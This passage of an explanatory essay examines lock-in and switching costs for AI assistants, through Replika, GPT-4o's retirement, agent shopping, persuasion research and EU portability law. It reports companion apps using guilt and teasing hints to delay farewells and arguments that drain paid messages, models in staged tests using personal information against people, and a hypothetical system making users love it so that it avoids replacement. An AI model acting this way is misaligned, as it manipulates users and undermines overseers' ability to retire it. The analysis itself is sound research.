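The case fits the theory of relational contracts better than it fits the standard story of hold-up. A promise that depends on future business is worth little once a company has no future business, and users could not take back what they had told it while the promise still held. Users also get nothing in return, because although bidders in a bankruptcy auction pay in advance for what they expect to earn from them, the money goes to the failed company's estate to pay its debts rather than to users through a low introductory price.

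The new owner has a reason to treat people well, because the accounts will be worth very little if everyone leaves. But it is a newly formed company with no reputation to protect. Deleting the chats may also not remove all the personal information in them. Character.AI trained its models on users' conversations, and Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, points out that models can retain personal information from their training.

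### Agents with access to accounts and payments

The effects of user-specific data may matter more when an AI agent can spend the user's money. Meta launched such an agent, called Muse, in September 2026. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes an agent that works for long periods, takes more initiative than a chatbot, and runs on its own virtual machine in Meta's cloud. It can order groceries or call customer service for the user, according to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026). CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reported that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts within a month and a half.

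OpenAI's equivalent, Dots, can browse, send email and buy things through the accounts a user connects. OpenAI opened it to $20 subscribers on December 2, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026).

Access to accounts doesn't itself tie anyone to an agent. Ruth can disconnect her email from one agent and connect it to another, but she can't easily move what the first has learned about using that access, such as which purchases need her approval, which supplier to try first and which tasks are unfinished. The Data Transfer Initiative describes an agent as a model plus a "harness", the surrounding software that holds its tools, memory, files and permissions. Personal data can be in any of these parts. The group considers this data richer than chat histories but harder to locate, and calls progress on portability so far "inconsistent and very incomplete".

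Agents also give the provider a new way to gain from a user's dependence. Suppose Ruth's agent spends $400 a month on her behalf, and the provider steers it towards sellers who charge 1% more and pay the provider a commission. That costs her $4 a month, which is less than the $4.17 she would tolerate. She is also much less likely to notice it than a higher fee. Neither Meta nor OpenAI is known to do this, but Muse is free and helps people buy things (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta launches Muse personal AI*), so Meta has to earn its money some other way.

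A commission would also give the provider more reason to keep its users. If Meta earned a few dollars a month from each person's shopping, it would lose that income when the person left, whereas a free user who sees no advertising brings in nothing. But on large or unusual purchases, the gain from steering the customer would probably grow faster than the value of keeping them, because a single bad recommendation can be worth more to the provider than a year of commissions.

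Agents could also make it easier to leave a service. The Data Transfer Initiative (2026) suggests that a user might connect an agent to two services through the Model Context Protocol and tell it to copy their data from one to the other. It also warns that agents can mishandle personal data, especially if someone hides malicious instructions in what the agents read. If the transfer worked, Ruth would spend much less time switching, but the agent still couldn't copy any data that the old service didn't make available to it.

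### New models and falling costs

Providers release better models every few months, which gives people a reason to reconsider their choice, but a lead that rivals soon match rarely justifies the switching cost. Leaving costs Ruth $50. If a rival's better model will keep its lead for only three months, she does better to wait for her own provider to catch up unless the rival's model is worth almost $17 a month more to her than her current one. If she could take 60% of the benefit of her data with her, an extra $7 a month would be enough. Rapid progress therefore helps new users immediately, but it helps Ruth mainly when she can take her data with her.

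The falling cost of running AI models helps in a different way. Suppose Ruth pays $20 a month and costs her provider $15 to serve. If the cost falls to $10 and the price stays the same, the provider's margin rises from $5 to $10. At the monthly discount factor of 0.95 used earlier, her future business is worth $190 instead of $95, so the provider has more to lose by driving her away. If competition lowers the price instead, she gets the saving directly.

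But a provider with locked-in customers can keep part of the saving. It could offer newcomers the same service for $16 and leave Ruth on her old plan at $20, and she would still be slightly better off staying. Her terms would not have worsened, but she would have missed a price cut, and she might never find out unless she looked at the prices for new customers.

But she doesn't have to move everything at once. She could give one-off spreadsheet problems to whichever assistant was best that month and benefit from most of the new models, but she would still need her old provider for the work that depends on her file.

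## Leverage other than price: attachment, secrets and influence

So far, leaving has meant that Ruth gets poorer service from a new assistant for a few months. But a provider can also have power over a user for reasons unrelated to how well the assistant works. The user may be attached to the assistant, so losing it would feel like losing a friend. The provider also keeps whatever the user has confided, and it may be able to use what it knows to steer the user's choices without demanding anything.

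### What happened when Replika changed

Replika is an app in which each user talks to an AI companion that can play a friend, partner or spouse. On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika's owner responded by removing erotic roleplay for users everywhere, without warning. Companions that had flirted back the day before now replied "let's change the subject".

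*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. After the update, negative posts rose from 23 to 141 a day, and positive ones from 24 to 60. The share of posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 0.13% to 0.65%, and the number containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321. The same weeks of 2022 showed no similar shift towards negative posts. However, people who post on such forums are probably more attached than most users, and the most upset had the most reason to post.

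The researchers also surveyed 101 users from these forums. These users felt closer to their companion than to a close friend, but not closer than to a close family member. In an experiment, 320 users of companion apps imagined an update that made their companion cold towards them. On average, they rated how much they would mourn the old version at 51 out of 100, compared with 8 if nothing had changed. An option to restore the old version reduced the rating to 39. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of five Reddit communities, found that users' reactions to such losses depended partly on whether they thought the change was reversible.

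Users can feel a loss even when an update improves their companion. Another 302 users imagined an update that let their companion talk to thousands more people and be in love with over 600 of them. They agreed that the updated companion was technically more capable, but rated their mourning at 40, compared with 14 when nothing changed.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, when it launched GPT-5. It restored the model within days, after protests, and retired it for good in February 2026. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts during nine days of the first protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work. One user wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Few users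 talked about moving to another service.

For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and classified them with a smaller OpenAI model. Of the 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or the relationship, and 28% said nothing else was as good. Only 11% mentioned personalized support or a shared history.

That last figure suggests that relationship-specific data was a small part of the complaint. Users still had their ChatGPT accounts, but the model they wanted was gone, and a copy of their data would not have brought it back. But most of the posts that mentioned personalized support or a shared history also mentioned trust or the relationship, so the history may have helped to create the attachment.

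Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that a system can come to feel irreplaceable as it learns about one person, whereas a generic model is easy to replace. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea in *Tailored to you*, in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot remembered nothing between sessions, another's received summaries of earlier sessions, and a third's received a profile based on a survey. How close people felt to the chatbot depended more on repeated contact than on personalization.

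Five days is a short time, and the researchers work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells a personalized assistant. But if the result holds over longer periods, a provider could get users attached without keeping much data about them, and limits on memory would do little to prevent this.

### Benefits to users, and protests that worked

Users get attached partly because AI companions help them. Replika users have reported less loneliness and fewer suicidal thoughts, and De Freitas and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI companions reduced loneliness. But *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a longer-term survey with 439 people in its second round, found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people. Surveys like this can't fully separate the effect of companions from the circumstances that lead people to use them. If the benefits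 are real, though, they give the provider more power over users, who have more to lose.

Attachment can also give users leverage. Lai uses the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit (leaving) and voice (staying and complaining). Users who can't bear to leave can still complain, and providers sometimes respond. Seven weeks after changing its companions, Replika let people who had joined before February 2023 restore their old ones. OpenAI (2026) said it restored GPT-4o because some paying users needed more time to adapt and preferred its warmth.

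The second protest over GPT-4o was larger but failed. By then, according to OpenAI, only 0.1% of users chose the model each day. That was still several hundred thousand people out of several hundred million, but the company could do without them. OpenAI also said that the earlier feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gives March 11 as the date GPT-5.1 was retired, less than a month after GPT-4o. Protest seems to work best when many paying customers join in, and even then a provider can later withdraw what it has conceded.

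### Companions that delay a goodbye

Some companion apps use emotional appeals to keep people talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, sent 200 farewells to each of six apps. Flourish, a wellness app, never replied manipulatively, but the other five did 37% of the time, ranging from 13.5% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz. Some of these replies made the user feel guilty for leaving, some hinted at something the user would miss, and some described physically holding the user back.

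The researchers then had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. When the companion replied with a polite farewell, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.2 messages. When it instead said it had one more thing to tell them, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. They stayed out of curiosity rather than enjoyment. Other tactics, such as pleading or pretending to grab the user's arm, made people angry, and many replied only to object or to be polite.

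In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15. It therefore works without accumulated data, although neither conversation was long enough to show what a year of confidences might add to its effect. Delaying the end of a chat does not necessarily keep a customer. When 1,137 people read such exchanges, the pleading and the arm-grabbing made them more inclined to quit the app, but the hint did not, so a provider would have most reason to keep using the hint.

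Apps can also make money directly from users' attachment. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns* (Hiniker, Chen and colleagues) includes reports from users that their companions started arguments with them, for instance by accusing them of not really loving the companion. The arguments used up their free messages, so they had to pay or watch adverts to continue. These accounts don't establish that anyone designed the apps to do this, because a model trained to keep people talking could learn to do it without being designed to.

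### Secrets that stay with the provider

Register, Khan and colleagues argue in *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* (2025) that people disclose more to an AI system when they treat it somewhat like a friend. Unlike a friend, the system can store everything indefinitely, and the company behind it may have access. Hiniker and colleagues found chatbots that encouraged such disclosures by promising not to "tell anyone". A chatbot cannot keep that promise if its provider stores the conversation.

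Ruth can avoid a price rise by leaving, but she can't take back what she has said about her divorce. Once she leaves, the provider can no longer lose her business, so only the law, concern for its reputation and the hope of winning her back restrain it. Her secrets are therefore less well protected than before she left, and the Character.AI sale showed that such secrets can also pass to a new owner.

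Knowing a user's secrets doesn't necessarily help a provider keep her. If the provider would treat them the same way whether she stayed or left, they should make no difference to her decision. They give the provider leverage only if she fears worse treatment as a former customer, which she could fear even if the provider never threatened her.

The file can also harm Ruth without anyone reading it. Register and colleagues distinguish between a system acquiring personal information and a person perceiving or understanding it. An algorithm could use the information to refuse a mortgage without any employee seeing it. They also draw on the theory of contextual integrity, which judges a flow of information by the norms of the setting it came from. Ruth's clients gave her their records so that she could do their bookkeeping. If she passes those records to an AI company, she exposes her clients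 too, and they have no subscription to cancel.

### Personalized persuasion

A provider that knows Ruth well might influence her without her noticing. It could choose the argument most likely to make her upgrade, or mention a product when she is tired and worried about money. Experiments have tested a simpler version of this by comparing personalized messages with generic ones.

Evidence is mixed on whether personal data makes AI more persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which messages that ChatGPT matched to people's personality or politics were more persuasive and increased their willingness to pay or donate. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic details about its opponent, but also cites large studies in which such targeting added little to a strong generic message.

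*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tested three ways to personalize political persuasion: putting personal details into the model's instructions, training the model on personalized conversations, and training another model to pick the most persuasive reply for each person. The details included people's age, education, party and reasons for their views. According to Akbulut and colleagues, personalization had a small effect compared with the model's size, training and rhetorical strategy.

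Results on donations are also mixed. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalized appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in another. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both studies. An assistant that treats old information about Ruth as current could therefore be less persuasive than one with no data about her.

None of these experiments gave a model a year of someone's conversations. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly used personalization, and most of the research tested a single message or encounter. The null results are good evidence that a few demographic facts add little to political persuasion, but much weaker evidence about how persuasive an assistant would be if it knew when a user's tax bill was due and what she regretted buying.

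Even a small effect could be valuable to the provider. Suppose personal data raises the share of users who accept a $240 annual upgrade from 5% to 6%. The provider gains an average of $2.40 per user, or $2.4 million from a million users. No individual can tell whether the data changed their decision, so the effect gives nobody a clear reason to leave.

### Unequal memory

In December 2025, Dorri and Zwick grouped several of these concerns under the term "memory power asymmetry", which means that one side of a relationship is far better at recording, keeping, finding and connecting what has happened between them. This differs from a seller's private knowledge of a product's faults, because both sides were present when the information arose. For example, if Ruth disputed a charge, the provider could search for what she had agreed to last spring, while she might remember it only vaguely.

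Dorri and Zwick propose that the more this imbalance favours leading firms, the higher users' switching costs and the larger those firms' long-term market share will be. They have not tested this themselves but offer it, like their prediction about data portability, for others to test.

The first half is plausible, but the second is less certain because, in Farrell and Klemperer's account, high switching costs can also lead a large seller to let smaller rivals grow. A test would also have to account for reverse causation, since a popular assistant accumulates more history by having more users.

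### The power to change a relationship

*Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (Lange, 2026) argues that the basic problem with AI companions is who controls them. A companion app presents a relationship between two parties, but a third, the provider, can decide how the companion behaves, change it, or end it. Third parties often influence human friends too. An employer, for example, may shape how a friend behaves at work, but can't rewrite her personality overnight, and she can resist.

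Lange argues that ordinary expectations of commitment and reconciliation depend on three conditions: each party's contributions are its own, no outsider can rewrite how either party behaves, and no outsider can replace one of them while the relationship supposedly continues. AI companions meet none of these conditions. Replika's companions, for example, turned cold because of a decision their provider had made, so they could not answer for the change as a friend would have to if asked why.

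Lange concludes that it is wrong to encourage the expectations of a personal relationship while keeping this power, unless something more important justifies it. Better behaviour by the AI system would not solve the problem, because the provider could still change that behaviour.

One argument for letting providers change models without users' consent is that they must be free to correct unsafe products. Replika changed its chatbot after a regulator raised concerns about children. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, then withdrew it within days. It did both unilaterally, and few people would want it to have needed users' consent for the withdrawal. OpenAI also considered it an improvement that GPT-5 produced less unhealthy emotional reliance than GPT-4o. The users most attached to a model may be both the most at risk from it and the most opposed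 to changing it.

The reply justifies many corrections, but it doesn't refute Lange's argument, which is about creating expectations the provider can't or won't meet. A company can keep the power to fix its product without designing it to seem like a permanent partner. Safety also doesn't justify every change. Replika's owner later restored erotic roleplay for existing users, so it evidently didn't consider the feature too dangerous for all of them. An option to return to the old version reduced mourning in the experiment, and it is reasonable in such a case, but not where the old version is itself dangerous.

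### Leverage held by an AI system

The provider is responsible for most of the leverage described so far. An AI system would need aims of its own to use secrets or influence for itself, and the evidence that current systems have lasting aims is mixed. AI models have used personal information against people in staged tests. Researchers designed these tests to see what a model might do under pressure, so we can't infer from them how often, if ever, assistants do this to real users.

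Users' attachment could protect an AI system even if the system did not aim to protect itself. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement. Something similar happened with GPT-4o, whose users kept it in ChatGPT for another six months. According to Wu, a member of OpenAI's technical staff had meanwhile publicly called it "an insufficiently aligned model".

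People campaigned to keep GPT-4o because they liked how it behaved, which doesn't require that GPT-4o wanted to survive. But a system that did want to avoid replacement would have a reason to make users love it, and its provider might struggle to tell this apart from good service. Users who defended the system would be acting freely, unlike victims of a threat, so they would have little reason to report a problem.

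## Data portability: the law, the technology and the measured effects

Ruth only needs her file, whereas GPT-4o's users wanted a withdrawn model back. Moving even part of that file would take away much of her provider's leverage. How much she can move depends partly on what the law requires her provider to hand over.

### Article 20 and the word "provided"

Article 20 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, lets people obtain the personal data they have provided to a company, in a "structured, commonly used and machine-readable format", and give it to another company. The right covers data that the company processes automatically, either with the person's consent or under a contract with them. People can also have the first company send the data directly to the second, where technically feasible.

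If Ruth lived in Ireland, she could use Article 20 to request the data her provider processes to run her assistant, because she has a contract with the provider. The provider would have a month to respond, or up to three for a complex request, and could rarely charge her.

The right to data portability covers only data that a person has "provided". Europe's privacy regulators interpret that word in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on the right to data portability* (2016), which the working party's successor, the European Data Protection Board, has endorsed. Under the guidelines, people provide both what they type into a form and what a service observes them doing, such as their searches or the heartbeat that a fitness tracker records. Inferred data is excluded, so an energy company would have to hand over a smart meter's raw readings but not the customer profile it had made from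 them. The guidelines also exclude anything a company creates by personalising its service.

The regulators wrote this before anyone used chatbots like Ruth's, and it does not fit them well. It clearly covers her own messages. The company's model generated the replies from those messages, so a strict reader could exclude them, although providers export both sides of the conversation anyway. A saved note that one of her clients pays late repeats something she said, while a note that she avoids conflict is an inference. Most of the notes that Dash and colleagues examined repeated something the user had said.

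Ruth could still see the inferences through a separate right of access, though not necessarily in a format that another program could use. If she then gave them to a rival, she would have provided them herself, so Article 20 would probably require the rival to export them if she left again, even though the first provider did not have to.

The right is weaker against the company receiving the data. The guidelines say that company does not have to accept the data, and no company has to keep its systems compatible with another's. Companies rarely send data directly to one another, and the Data Transfer Initiative doubts that technical difficulty can still explain this.

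### European rules for gatekeepers and cloud services

The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA) goes further. Its Article 6(9) applies to gatekeepers, very large companies that the European Commission has designated because other businesses depend on them to reach customers. A gatekeeper must let users take the data they provide or generate, free of charge, and give them and anyone they authorise continuous, real-time access to it. With this access, Ruth could keep a second assistant up to date with everything she told the first. She would no longer have to teach both, which was the main drawback of keeping a second assistant.

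No standalone AI assistant appears to fall under the rule yet. The act lists ten types of core platform service, which include search engines, browsers and virtual assistants but not generative AI. A gatekeeper's duties apply only to the services that the European Commission has named, of which there are 23 according to one of its annual reports. ICLE, a law and economics centre, concludes that a company cannot become a gatekeeper through its AI products alone unless they fit an existing type. The law firm Hausfeld's *Regulating artificial intelligence* argues that the act may already apply, because some AI products could count as virtual assistants and because gatekeepers build AI into services that the Commission has already named.

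The DMA defines a virtual assistant as software that handles requests and, based on them, gives access to other services or controls devices. An agent such as Muse or Dots, which sends email and buys groceries, fits this definition well, unlike a chatbot that only answers questions. The change from chatbots to agents may therefore do more than any amendment to bring assistants under the DMA.

Tech Policy Press' *What the EU’s First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* reports that the Commission left the list of service types unchanged in its 2026 review and declined to add generative AI. By then, the Commission had designated no virtual assistants. According to the European Commission, reviews take place every three years, so the next is due in 2029, but it can designate a service that fits an existing type before then. The European Parliament (2026) has pointed out that AI assistants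 are reshaping competition and users' access to digital services.

ChatGPT does fall under a different law, the Digital Services Act. The Commission designated it a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026 (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). OpenAI must now assess the risks of ChatGPT's search function, pay for independent audits and publish reports, but none of this entitles Ruth to her file. The DMA also covers search engines, and ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users, so the Commission might designate it under that law too. Article 6(9) would then probably cover Ruth's searches, but not necessarily her conversations about late payers.

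The EU's Data Act deals with switching more directly. It has applied since September 12, 2025, and places switching duties on providers of cloud and online software services, according to Secure Privacy's *GDPR Right to Data Portability*. Providers can require no more than two months' notice and must then normally complete the move within 30 days. From January 12, 2027, they can't charge for the move. Customers can take their input data, the output and the related metadata, but not the provider's trade secrets.

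The act defines a data processing service as one that gives on-demand access to a shared pool of computing resources. That clearly covers rented servers, but whether it covers a $20 chat subscription is debatable. Services that sell to businesses have more reason to prepare for the act. *Switching and Data Portability at nele.ai* (2026), a page by one such service, lists the data its customers can export, the data they can't, and the formats. The data of a bookkeeper whose employer pays for the assistant might therefore be better protected than Ruth's, but the employer would hold the right to move it.

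### American state laws

The United States has no general federal right to data portability. According to the Data Transfer Initiative, Utah's Digital Choice Act, passed in 2025, places substantial portability duties on social media services, and legislators in several other states have proposed similar laws. The Utah act was written for people who would otherwise lose their contacts when they left a social media service, and it would not help someone leave an AI assistant.

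California's consumer privacy law is more useful to her, because it covers personal information held by large businesses of any kind. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people's right to know what a business holds about them includes inferences the business has made itself, unless it can show that disclosing them would reveal a trade secret. This gives Californians a way to see what an assistant has inferred about them. It is less clear that the business must supply these inferences in a form that a rival's software can read.

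### What the laws leave out

The table applies the three European rules to the layers of Ruth's file. The entries follow from the wording of the laws, and a court might read some of them differently.

| Layer | GDPR, Article 20 | DMA, Article 6(9), if it applied | Data Act, if it applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's messages and uploaded files | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The assistant's replies | Unclear | Probably | Yes |
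| Saved notes of what she said | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conclusions and summaries about her | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| Searchable index of her chats | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| A model add-on trained on her | No | Unclear | Probably not |
| Encrypted reasoning | No | Unclear | Probably not |

The exclusions matter less than their number suggests, because a new provider can cheaply rebuild the index and draw its own conclusions from the transcripts. Ruth would lose more if the old assistant had drawn conclusions from material she can't export, such as an account she has since disconnected. For most users, the larger gap is that no rule currently requires an AI provider to accept imported data or keep a rival's copy up to date.

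The principles in the Data Transfer Initiative's *AI & Data Portability* would set a different scope for portability, leaving out training data and model weights but including personal data that a provider uses to customise its service. That would cover most of the conclusions about Ruth. The Initiative also wants companies to exchange data on reciprocal terms. Some people who are wary of regulating AI also support portability. ITIF's *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy*, a think tank report that argues against restricting personalization in advance, recommends letting users move their profiles between services.

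### Shared formats

A ChatGPT export is a set of files in OpenAI's own format. *OpenAI / ChatGPT*, a guide by the independent project Portable AI Memory, lists separate files for conversations, account details, ratings and shared links, and warns that providers can change their formats without notice. Conversations can branch, because editing an earlier message starts a new branch. A program that read the branches as one continuous exchange might mix the quarterly summary Ruth rejected with the one she kept.

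A shared format would save a lot of work. If ten services each need to read the other nine's exports, they need 90 converters. With a shared format, each service needs one converter to write it and one to read it, or 20 in all. Adding an eleventh service would take 20 more converters without the shared format and two more with it.

The Data Transfer Initiative began working on such a format with Inflection, the company behind the chatbot Pi. The initiative's *An inflection point for personal AI portability* (2024) set out a plan for a data model that several companies could adopt and build into open-source transfer software. The group now has a specification for chats that covers messages, their context and metadata. An agent's personal data would be harder to standardise because it is harder to locate.

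*Memory Belongs to the User* (Kryvoblotskyi, Stulova and Hamolia, 2026), published by the software company MacPaw, proposes an open standard for moving the memory itself between assistants. The user would hold the memory as a set of plain files. An assistant would leave unchanged any part of a file it could not interpret, so Ruth could use a basic assistant for a month and then give the complete files to a better one.

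### AI as a translator

Language models may reduce the need for services to agree on a data format. The Data Transfer Initiative's *The path forward for AI personal data portability* suggests that a shared format is no longer needed if the new service can interpret data in any format.

Marro and Torr (2026), in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, extend this argument to online services in general. An AI agent can match the fields in one company's data to those in another's and write the code to convert between them. If a company gives programs no access to the data, the agent can use the company's website as a person would. AI agents' success rate on WebArena, a test of website tasks, rose from under 9% in 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, close to the human score of 78.2%. Marro and Torr conclude that companies can no longer keep users from leaving by making their systems incompatible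 with others.

That is convincing about formats, but an agent still can't copy what the old provider withholds. If an export does not record whether Ruth stated a fact or the assistant guessed it, translating the file won't recover that information. Many companies' terms also forbid automated access, and some companies are already taking steps to block it. Agents would be much more useful to Ruth if she had a legal right to the data, because her provider would then have to release it.

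Using agents adds the risk of malicious instructions, and Marro and Torr warn that people who only supervise an automatic process are slow to step in when it fails. Somebody would also need to check that a transfer was complete, which is easier with a published format than with code an agent wrote for a single use. *Dismantling the Barriers to Personal Data Portability* (Borem and Dusseault, 2026) lists usability and a lack of trust between services as barriers, along with incompatible systems. Translation mainly helps with incompatible systems.

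### Evidence from telephones and banks

Letting customers keep their telephone numbers when they switch provider can lower prices. Viard's study of toll-free numbers found that prices fell after businesses could keep theirs. *The Economic Impact of Wireless Number Portability* (Minjung Park, 2011) examined American mobile plans around November 2003, when consumers gained the same right. Prices fell by about 1% on the plans with the fewest minutes, about 5% on medium plans and about 7% on the largest.

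Customers who never switched could benefit too, because carriers had to compete for people who could now leave. A 7% cut on a $20 subscription would save Ruth $1.40 a month. This is similar in size to the effect in the worked example, where partial portability lowered her provider's maximum overcharge by $2.50 a month. But a phone number is unusually easy to move, because it works just as well with the new carrier on the first day and regulators made the carriers cooperate.

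Open banking is a closer comparison because it involves a customer's history. It lets people share their bank records with other lenders and financial apps. Tania Babina and colleagues, in *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry*, count 49 countries that have adopted such policies and find that investment in financial technology companies rose afterwards. In British data, consumers used open banking to get advice and credit, and small businesses formed new relationships with technology-based lenders. Countries where people already trusted financial technology companies were more likely to adopt the policy, so some of the increase in investment might have happened anyway.

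In Britain, regulators made the largest banks build a common interface through which other companies could fetch a customer's data if the customer agreed. This is much closer to the continuous access the DMA requires than to the downloads most companies offer under Article 20.

### Audits of Article 20

Fenwick, Fertik and colleagues (2025), in *Data Portability Revisited*, argue that current European portability law serves companies' interests more than users'. They cite two tests of how companies comply with Article 20. In one, *The Right to Data Portability in Practice* (2019), Janis Wong and Tristan Henderson sent 230 requests to a wide range of organisations and received many different file formats, not all of which met the law's requirements.

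In *Data Portability Between Online Services* (2021), Emmanuel Syrmoudis and colleagues examined whether a person could export data from one service and import it into another, using 182 services that included the 100 websites Europeans visited most. The leading services exported more data than their smaller competitors, accepted more imports, and checked people's identities more carefully.

This was surprising, because a company with many customers to lose should want to export as little as the law allows. Syrmoudis and colleagues think the leading companies risked little by exporting generously, because no system existed for moving data directly, so few people would use an export to leave. Large companies can also spend more on compliance. Either way, a full download is weak evidence that customers can switch easily, and this applies to ChatGPT's export too.

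Neither audit measured prices or how many people switched, so they don't show that Article 20 had no effect on competition. But unlike number portability and open banking, Article 20 did not require companies to connect their systems. If Ruth's rights followed the same pattern, requiring companies to connect their systems would help her more than letting her export more kinds of data.

### How portability could backfire

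*Does Data Portability Facilitate Entry?* (Lam and Liu, 2020) shows how portability could strengthen an established company. People share more data when they know they can take it with them. The company learns from this extra data, and users who leave cannot take away what it has learned from the others.

The earlier model of Ruth's teaching can illustrate this. When nothing was portable, she taught the assistant for five hours and created $50 of value, all of which she would lose by leaving. When 60% was portable, she taught it for eight hours and created $80, of which she would lose $32. Portability therefore cuts her loss from leaving by $18. But if the provider's other customers also teach the assistant more, and the pooled data makes it worth $20 more to her, that gain exceeds the $18, and a new company would find it slightly harder to win her than if nothing were portable.

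The result depends on the provider getting a large advantage from pooled data that its rivals can't match. If the leading models are as interchangeable as Bogen believes, no provider has much of an advantage like this, and portability should make it easier for new companies to compete.

Portability could also discourage investment, as it did in Jin and Vasserman's simulation of a rule that made a car insurer share what it had learned. *Data Portability in a Data-Driven World* argues that the companies that pay for the analysis create the added value in inferred data. That is a good reason to exclude from portability a risk score that an insurer spent years developing, but a poor one to exclude a note that Ruth prefers short emails, which a model wrote in a second from her own words. European regulators exclude both because their test is whether the company created the data, regardless of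 how much work that took.

In *Open Banking*, He, Huang and Zhou (2023) present a model in which open banking can leave every borrower worse off, even though each is free not to share their data. One reason is that a lender with better technology, once it also has the bank's data, may judge borrowers so much better than the bank that the bank stops competing hard for them.

The other reason is that lenders may treat a refusal as a bad sign. In the earlier lending example, a bank needed $111 back on a $100 loan to a firm it knew nothing about, and $125 from a firm it knew was bad. If nearly all good firms share their records, lenders will assume that a firm that refuses is probably bad and ask it for close to $125. A good firm that wants to keep its records private would then have to repay up to $14 more on the loan.

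Ruth's choice of assistant involves little of this, because providers rarely need to judge whether a customer is a good risk. But other companies do, and they can easily request the file because she can easily produce it. A health insurer, for example, might offer a discount to applicants who shared their chat history and suspect that those who refused were worse risks.

### Simulations of portable profiles

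Researchers at the University of Colorado have simulated portability for services that recommend films or products. McKinnie and Canel (2025), in *Fairness for niche users and providers*, based their simulated viewers on the ratings of 6,040 real people. All the viewers began with a general service and could later move to one that recommended only horror, the favourite genre of 1.47% of them. Buhayh, Canel and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem*, then tested films, books and video games, using three recommendation methods and running each combination five times.

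Both studies compared four rules for what happens to a user's profile after a switch. The first column of results shows how relevant horror fans' recommendations were in 2025, with a score of 0.246 when they had no choice of service. The second shows the improvement for fans of platform games in 2026, using the method that produced the largest differences.

| Rule when a user switches | Horror fans' score | Gain for platform-game fans |
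|---|---|---|
| Old service keeps the profile, new one starts afresh | 0.525 | 192% |
| Old service deletes it, new one starts afresh | 0.508 | 192% |
| Profile moves and the old service deletes it | 0.501 | 28% |
| Both services can use it | 0.511 | 22% |

In the first study, having a second service more than doubled the horror fans' score, while the rule for profiles made little difference. That study ran each rule only once, so its small differences could be due to chance. In the second, the game fans did much better when profiles did not move with users. The other two methods gave them gains of 47% to 57% without portability and 25% to 30% with it. Buhayh and colleagues think that people with mainstream tastes tried the specialist service and brought profiles that made its recommendations less specialised. With books, the two groups had similar tastes and the rule made little difference.

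Film-makers had different interests from viewers. In the 2025 study, makers of horror films got 68 clicks when there was only a general service. They got just under 300 when there was also a new service that couldn't use viewers' existing profiles, and 550 or more when it could.

These services work by comparing users, so one person's imported profile affects what other people see. But a rival assistant that imported Ruth's file would use it to answer Ruth, and would serve its other customers no worse. The simulated viewers also had fixed tastes that a service could learn within days, so they lost little by starting again. Ruth would lose more, because her file also records facts about the past. The simulations still suggest that a new assistant should be selective about what it imports, which fits the evidence that memory systems already bring up irrelevant details.

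### Other people's data

Ruth's chats contain her clients' names, debts and habits. Under the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines, her provider could not refuse an export for that reason. A phone customer, for example, can get their call records even though the records identify the people they called. But the company that receives the export may not use other people's data for its own purposes, such as advertising to them or building profiles of them.

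The guidelines let the new company process such data only if the user alone controls it and uses it for personal or household needs. Bookkeeping for clients is not a personal or household need, so Ruth and her new provider would need some other legal ground and might have to ask her clients for permission. It is also hard to see how this standard would let a company train its models on imported chats, as Google does where its import tool is available.

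The guidelines recommend that both companies let users choose which data to move and leave out other people's data. Leaving out that data would make Ruth's file much less useful, since an assistant can't help her chase a late payer without knowing who it is. She could more easily leave out data about former clients.

### The risks of a single file

An export puts a year of private conversations into one readable file. The article by Tech and Social Cohesion calls a portable profile "a portable dossier" and discusses conflict zones, where soldiers at a checkpoint might search a phone and find everything its owner has told an AI. Ruth is more likely to lose a laptop or have her husband's lawyer ask to see the file.

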